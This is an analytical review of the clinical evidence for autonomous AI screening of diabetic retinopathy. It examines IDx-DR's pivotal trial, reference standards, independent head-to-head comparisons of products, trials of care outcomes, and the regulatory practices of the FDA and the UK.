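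Abràmoff and colleagues write that they registered the study before it started, but they give March 3 as the first day of enrollment and March 29 as the date of registration. Unless one of the dates is wrong, they registered the study almost four weeks late. This probably did little harm, because nobody analyzed the data partway through.

Graders at the Wisconsin reading center set the Level I standard using wide stereo photographs and OCT scans, and the Level II standard using only the handheld pictures.

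| Reader of the handheld pictures | Standard | Sensitivity, by eye | Specificity, by eye |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Level II | 97.3% | 82.7% |
| AI | Level I | 79.6% | 88.4% |
| Reading-center graders | Level I | 67.2% | 99.8% |

The AI missed 14 of the 60 eyes with vision-threatening disease, mostly eyes with macular edema. The graders missed all 14 too when they had only the handheld pictures, so the AI looks nearly perfect against the Level II standard. A study that used only that standard would not have revealed these errors. This is the best evidence in any of Abràmoff's trials that the choice of standard matters, because the AI, the eyes and the pictures stayed the same when the standard changed.

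The claim that the AI "outperforms even the most experienced retinal experts" is less convincing. The AI found more disease in the same pictures, but it also flagged about 12% of the eyes without disease, while the graders flagged 0.2%. Sensitivity and specificity add up to 168% for the AI and 167% for the graders, so the AI may have found more disease largely because it flags eyes more readily.

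The AI's sensitivity may also be lower than reported. To succeed, the trial had to show sensitivity above 75%, and the lower confidence bound was 75.1%. In their worst-case analysis, Abràmoff and colleagues count 220 of 341 diseased eyes as found. Only 311 diseased eyes were in the main analysis, so the other 30 must be eyes without a usable AI result. Without those 30, the AI found 220 of 311, or 71%. The planned analysis resampled the eyes and raised the share of severe cases to match the expected population, which may explain some of the gap between 71% and the reported 79.6%. If these counts are right, the trial's success depended on that adjustment.

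Counted by person, the new system's sensitivity was 81.5%, compared with 87.2% for the tabletop camera in 2018. Abràmoff and colleagues argue that a cheaper camera will reach more patients, and calculate that the new system will find more disease overall if at least 7% more people use it. That seems achievable, but they leave out false alarms, which rose from about 9% to 18% of people without the disease.

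### From a positive result to a risk

Abràmoff and colleagues also translate the AI's answers into forecasts. Using observational studies and the untreated group in the original ETDRS trial, they estimate that without treatment, 18.5% of people at level 35 or above will develop proliferative retinopathy within three years, compared with at most 1.8% of people at level 20 or below. They assign the 18.5% risk to everyone the AI flags and a risk below 1.8% to everyone it clears.

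But only 71% of the people the AI flagged had the disease, and 12% of those it cleared had it. If the cases it missed have the average risk, the forecast should be about 14% after a positive result and 4% after a negative one. The missed cases are probably milder than average, so the 4% may be somewhat too high.

The forecasts of vision loss have a bigger problem. According to the paper, a positive result means an 11% risk of losing at least 15 letters on an eye chart within one year without treatment, and a 35% risk within three. But in the methods section, Abràmoff and colleagues derive these numbers for people with center-involved macular edema, and only 43 of the 311 diseased eyes had macular edema of any kind. The numbers are also extrapolations. In the trials behind them, 24% of untreated people with the older form of edema lost that much vision in three years, as did 12% of people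 with center-involved edema who had laser treatment. The paper doesn't show how these figures lead to 35%.

### Diseases without a Level I standard

For some diseases, researchers cannot ethically build a Level I standard. In their 2021 paper, Abràmoff, Cunningham and colleagues give the example of retinopathy of prematurity, a retinal disease in premature babies. Linking its grades to outcomes now might mean leaving treatable babies untreated, so they accept Level II and call a demand for Level I "an impossible hurdle". The ETDRS scale ranks high partly because a trial decades ago left patients untreated. A disease's place in the ranking therefore depends on its research history as well as the developer's care.

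Experts had several scales for grading age-related macular degeneration, which damages the center of the retina in older people, but had not agreed on which to use for testing AI. *Reference Standard for Validation of Age-Related Macular Degeneration Screening Algorithms* (2026), by Domalpally, Chew and colleagues, including Abràmoff, reports an effort to choose one by polling experts anonymously over several rounds. The FDA supplied questions but did not vote. The panel chose the Beckman scale and endorsed it as a Level I standard. The scale stages the disease by deposits called drusen, changes in pigment and signs of late disease.

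Nine of the 11 panelists supported that choice. The study's rule for consensus allowed no more than 20% of the answers to fall outside the three-point band around the median, so one more dissenter would have prevented a consensus. Domalpally and colleagues applied the rule inconsistently. Eight panelists agreed that one type of deposit could be left out of the standard, and eight agreed that screening should be for people over 50, but the paper reports a consensus only on the deposits.

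Experts can choose a grading scale by vote, but they have to follow patients over time to show that its grades predict vision loss. The Beckman scale has such evidence, mostly from White patients and from color photographs. The panel wants to add findings from OCT scans, and Domalpally and colleagues say that researchers still have to test the updated scale in primary care and in more diverse groups. The panelists also split on whether to count pigment changes that only an OCT scan reveals. In a person with medium-sized drusen, a pigment change raises the grade from early disease, which needs no referral, to intermediate disease, which does. Until researchers settle whether to count these changes, the same AI could get different scores in two studies of the same patients.

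## The case for other kinds of evidence

The surest way to remove differences between studies is to run several AI systems on the same images and judge them all by one reference standard. A company testing its own product has little reason to do this, but independent researchers have done it using archives from large screening services. Their results give buyers information that Abràmoff's kind of trial can't.

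### Comparing products on one archive

In *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study*, Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues (2021) tested seven algorithms from five companies on 311,604 images of 23,724 US veterans, taken in Seattle and Atlanta between 2006 and 2018. They had invited 23 companies, but only these five took part, even though the products would be kept anonymous. Every algorithm already had regulatory approval or was in clinical use somewhere. Eye specialists regraded 735 of the screening visits without seeing the original grades. Measured against the specialists' grades, the Veterans Affairs graders had a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 84%, and only one algorithm did about as well on both. The worst algorithm missed 26% of the proliferative cases.

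Cleland, Tufail and colleagues (2025), in *Independent and openly reported head-to-head comparative validation studies of AI medical devices*, complain about the anonymity, comparing it to a cancer trial in which one drug prolongs life but nobody may learn its name. Eyenuk (2021) had already announced in a commentary that the best algorithm was its own product, EyeArt, but buyers still don't know which product missed a quarter of the most dangerous cases.

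Several of Cleland's coauthors had helped to run a second comparison, which did name the products. In *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (2025), Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues tested eight products on images from about 200,000 consecutive visits to the National Health Service (NHS) eye screening program in North East London.

| | Lee and colleagues | Rudnicka and colleagues |
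|---|---|---|
| Companies invited | 23 | 25 |
| Companies taking part | 5 | 8 |
| What counted as disease | Any retinopathy, or unreadable pictures | Disease that the English program refers to a hospital |
| Reference standard for the full archive | Original VA grades | Final grade from up to three NHS graders |
| Sensitivity | 51% to 86% | 84% to 99% |
| False alarms | 16% to 40% of people without disease | 4% to 61% of people with no retinopathy |

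The size of the London archive matters most for severe disease. It held 1,978 visits by people with proliferative retinopathy, according to a 2026 review in Retinal Physician, while the IDx-DR trial included 16 such people. With that many cases, a measured sensitivity of 95% has a margin of error of about one percentage point. Each of the eight products detected at least 95.8% of these cases, close to the 96.4% detected by the program's first-level human graders.

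The products differed far more in their false alarms, which affect how much work they save. In the English program, which screens 2.2 million people a year, the best of the eight products would spare human graders about 1.7 million visits and the worst about 570,000. Eight separate company trials, each with its own patients and cameras, could not have shown this difference reliably.

Abràmoff does not seem to have answered either study in print, but one could reply with his 2021 paper, where he argued that a test should include the real workflow and a rigorous reference standard. Lee's results partly support him on workflow. Atlanta dilated every patient's pupils and had technicians retake poor pictures, and its graders found 2.5% of visits unreadable. Seattle did not dilate routinely, and 16.2% of its visits were unreadable. In a prospective study in Thailand, described in Retinal Physician,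 an AI matched retina specialists but rejected between 8% and 39% of the images, and poor lighting and slow connections disrupted the clinics. These problems would not show up in an archive with only successful pictures.

Eyenuk similarly objected that the VA study by Lee and colleagues had no ETDRS grading, did not follow the company's imaging protocol, and counted unreadable pictures as positive. When Eyenuk separated the unreadable pictures from the positive ones, EyeArt's sensitivity rose from 80% to 99%. Most of its apparent misses must therefore have been visits where the specialists found the pictures unreadable and the AI cleared the patient. Eyenuk has an obvious interest in the higher figure, and a patient with an unreadable picture still needs an exam.

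The reference standard is a weakness of the London study. Every grade of "some retinopathy" received a second reading, but only 10% of the grades of "no retinopathy" did. If a first-level grader missed a case and nobody rechecked it, the study counted an AI's correct detection as a false alarm. Rudnicka and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favors the human graders.

The workflow objection is weaker here because the program's regular staff photographed its usual patients, and the AI would analyze the same kind of pictures in practice. Humans would also grade the pictures of everyone it flagged. For choosing among products in an established program, this archive is better evidence than a set of small trials. It is much weaker evidence of how a product would perform in a primary care office that has just bought its first retinal camera.

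Cleland and colleagues want researchers to register such comparisons, set the required performance in advance and use images that no participant has trained on. Abràmoff could hardly object, except to the use of old images. Both research teams invited his company, but it took part in neither study. The papers give no reason, and most of the other companies did not take part either. Grzybowski and Brona (2021), in *Analysis and Comparison of Two Artificial Intelligence Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Algorithms*, compared IDx-DR with a competitor, Retinalyze, on images from a Polish program, but they chose a non-representative sample. IDx-DR therefore has no result from a large comparison to set beside its own trial.

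### Measuring care instead of accuracy

A correct diagnosis doesn't help a patient who never gets treatment. The 2026 review *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* notes that most of the evidence on AI for retinal images still comes from accuracy studies rather than trials that measure patient outcomes. Abràmoff has responded to this criticism by helping to run randomized trials of care, although he had earlier argued against one kind of randomized trial.

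In the ACCESS trial (2024), Wolf, Channa and colleagues, including Abràmoff, enrolled 164 people aged 8 to 21 at a pediatric diabetes center. Staff offered half of them an AI eye exam on the spot and referred the others to an eye care provider. Within six months, everyone in the AI group had completed an eye exam, compared with 22% of the referred group.

The 100% is less surprising than it looks, because the AI exam counted as the completed exam and took place at a clinic the participants were already visiting. The follow-up visits are more informative. The AI gave 25 of the 81 people in its group an abnormal result, and 16 of those 25 then saw an eye care provider. That is 20% of the AI group, about the same as the 22% of the control group who saw one. So the AI did not clearly increase eye care visits, but it changed who made them. That helps only if the AI correctly identifies who needs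 a visit, so a trial of care like this one still relies on an earlier trial of accuracy.

In 2023, Abràmoff, Whitestone and colleagues reported another randomized trial in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity*. They randomized clinic days rather than patients at an eye clinic in Bangladesh, which ran with the AI on 51 days and without it on 54. On AI days, patients whom the AI cleared could finish their visit without seeing the specialist. The clinic completed 1.59 visits per specialist per hour with the AI and 1.14 without it, an increase of 40%. Here too the measure favors the AI almost by definition, since a visit that takes none of the specialist's time still counts as complete. The trial does show that the time saved was not lost elsewhere in the clinic, but neither trial measured whether patients kept more of their sight.

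*Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials* (2026), by Abràmoff and others, reports on an expert panel that discussed this gap, using a trial of AI eye exams in young people as its example. Fourteen US experts took part, and ten completed the second survey, where a statement needed 80% agreement to count as consensus. They agreed that researchers must compare the AI with the care an ophthalmologist would provide. One panelist wrote that "the AI tool per se has zero social value", and the panel agreed that the AI's social value depends on how many people get diagnosed and treated.

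The experts disagreed about whether to screen people when treatment is unavailable. Some thought screening without follow-up could waste resources, and one pointed to melanoma, where finding more cases has not improved long-term outcomes. Others worried that this reasoning would become an excuse not to screen uninsured people. They also debated whether researchers should book appointments for participants who don't arrange their own. Doing so would protect those participants, but the trial would no longer show what happens in an ordinary clinic.

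In its final recommendations, the panel asks that trials assess whether patients can get follow-up care, "rather than measuring accuracy alone". It also asks for a plan, written beforehand, that specifies how large a difference between groups of patients would require changes to the AI or prevent its use. The 2018 IDx-DR trial would not have met the first of these recommendations. Abràmoff's coauthorship of the paper suggests that he now accepts accuracy as only part of the evidence, although a coauthor need not agree with every recommendation.

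### Testing software that keeps changing

A trial locks the software, but developers keep improving it and may have a newer version by the time a new trial ends. In the 2021 paper, Abràmoff, Cunningham and colleagues partly address this by fitting the test to the change. If a company only moves its program to different hardware, it can check that the answers stay the same. If it changes the algorithm, an independent custodian that has kept the original trial's images and gradings in escrow can run the new version on them. The developer never sees the data, and the custodian records every use.

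Testing a system with a new camera requires new pictures. The 2021 paper suggests comparing the modified system's answers with those of the original system, a method it calls recursive validation. This saves the work of grading the pictures, but it treats the original system as correct. If the modified system catches a case that the original missed, the comparison counts it as a disagreement.

Rerunning an algorithm on escrowed images is a retrospective study, so Abràmoff's own proposal implies that old images can be good enough for some decisions. The images must come from the right patients and clinics, with a rigorous reference standard, and developers must not have used them before. That last condition gets harder to meet with every reuse. Suppose a company submits 20 new versions, none better than the original, and each has a 5% chance of looking better by luck. If those chances are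 independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one version will look better. Versions of the same program tend to make the same mistakes, so the true figure would be lower, but it would still rise with each attempt.

Repeated testing on the same data can lead to overfitting, in which software comes to suit one set of test cases without improving on new patients. Keeping the data in escrow slows overfitting but can't stop it, because the developer learns something about the hidden data even from a simple pass or fail. Abràmoff and his coauthors acknowledge the problem, say that statistical methods can estimate how serious it is, and propose adding new patients to the old ones, but they don't say how many times the data can safely be reused.

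They also want companies to monitor their systems after approval, but they see this as difficult in practice, because a clinic would lose most of the convenience it bought the AI for if every monitored patient needed expert photographs and an OCT scan. Checking a sample would be much cheaper. In the IDx-DR trial, about 4% of the people the AI cleared had the disease. If that rate doubled, a conventional statistical test would have an 80% chance of detecting the change with full exams of roughly 200 cleared patients. That is a modest burden for a company whose trial enrolled 900 people, though detecting a smaller increase, or one limited to a single clinic, would take many more exams.

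The 2026 study measured IDx-DR's accuracy in ordinary use. *Artificial Intelligence Improves Patient Follow-Up in a Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Program*, which Digital Diagnostics summarizes on its website, looks at follow-up and covers 2,243 adults in the San Francisco Bay Area. Patients with a positive result were more likely to see an ophthalmologist when the program used IDx-DR than when humans read the pictures. But the AI's results arrived within 48 hours, while human readings took up to seven days, so faster human grading might have had some of the same effect.

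### Accuracy and reach

The most serious objection for patients is that a demanding trial can keep a useful test from them. IDx received FDA authorization 17 months after it registered its trial, not counting the time it spent planning. Trials also cost money, so requiring them favors companies like Abràmoff's that have already paid for one. Eyenuk, which has also paid for a trial, argues that products with FDA clearance need no further testing of the kind Lee and colleagues recommend, a position that suits the evidence it already has.

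The best tool for making the objection comes from Abràmoff himself. The 2021 paper defines "population achieved sensitivity" as the share of all sick people in a population whom a test finds, including those who never take it:

population sensitivity = (s × c × p) / (c × p + (1 − c) × q)

Here s is the test's sensitivity, c is the share of people tested, p is the prevalence of disease among those tested, and q is the prevalence among everyone else. If p and q are equal, the formula reduces to s × c, which is how the 2021 paper gets its figure of 13% of cases found (0.85 × 0.15 ≈ 0.13). People who skip exams are often sicker, which makes the true figure lower. If 20% of the tested people and 30% of the untested people had the disease, the figure would be 9%.

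A less accurate test can find more disease if it reaches more people. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 people with diabetes, 2,000 have retinopathy that needs a specialist. Test A is more accurate, but Test B is cheaper and more clinics offer it.

| Illustrative example | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 87% | 75% |
| Specificity | 91% | 85% |
| Share of people tested | 30% | 50% |
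| Sick people found | 522 | 750 |
| Sick people wrongly cleared | 78 | 250 |
| Healthy people wrongly flagged | 216 | 600 |

Test B finds 228 more sick people than Test A, and it would still find more as long as it reached at least 16% more people. But it would fail a trial like IDx-DR's, which required evidence that sensitivity was above 75%. A regulator that applied this threshold to every test would keep Test B off the market even though it finds more disease.

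The formula leaves out the last two rows of the table. Test B wrongly clears 250 people, and the harm is greatest for those who would otherwise have had a good exam. The 600 false alarms also take up appointments that sick people need. Test B therefore makes the most sense where few people get exams now and specialists have time for more patients.

Abràmoff and his coauthors accept much of this. They write that regulators should consider population sensitivity when setting the minimum for a test, and should weigh the burden on developers against the harm from lack of access. They also warn against leaving the minimum to doctors' intuition. In a survey they cite, 80% of pediatricians wanted a test for strep throat to have a sensitivity of at least 95%, which no feasible test could reach. The paper doesn't include a worked example in which a regulator accepts lower accuracy, or less evidence,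 because more people will get the test.

### What regulators accept

The FDA has authorized more than 1,000 AI devices, most of them without the kind of trial Abràmoff wants. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) reviewed the agency's public summaries for 903 of these devices. Only 505 summaries reported a study of clinical performance. Of those studies, 193 were retrospective, 41 prospective and 12 randomized, while many summaries did not make the design clear. Some companies may have done prospective studies that the summaries omit, but buyers can't tell from the public record.

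About three quarters of the 903 devices were for radiology, where software usually assists a doctor. Abràmoff's argument is mainly about autonomous AI, where the FDA's practice is much closer to his view. The FDA has cleared three autonomous systems for diabetic retinopathy (LumineticsCore, EyeArt and AEYE-DS), and the companies behind all three ran prospective trials. But his main cautionary example, the mammography software that Fenton studied, was assistive. If that example is a good reason to demand prospective evidence, it also applies to the hundreds of devices that reached the market without any.

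*Generating evidence to support the role of AI in diabetic eye screening* (Macdonald, Zhelev and colleagues, 2025) sets out how the UK National Screening Committee would weigh the evidence for adding AI to England's program. According to Retinal Physician, most commercial systems lack both the comparative accuracy data from diverse populations and the prospective studies of the AI in use that the committee's criteria call for. The 2018 IDx-DR trial supplied neither, because it tested a single product and nobody acted on the AI's output.
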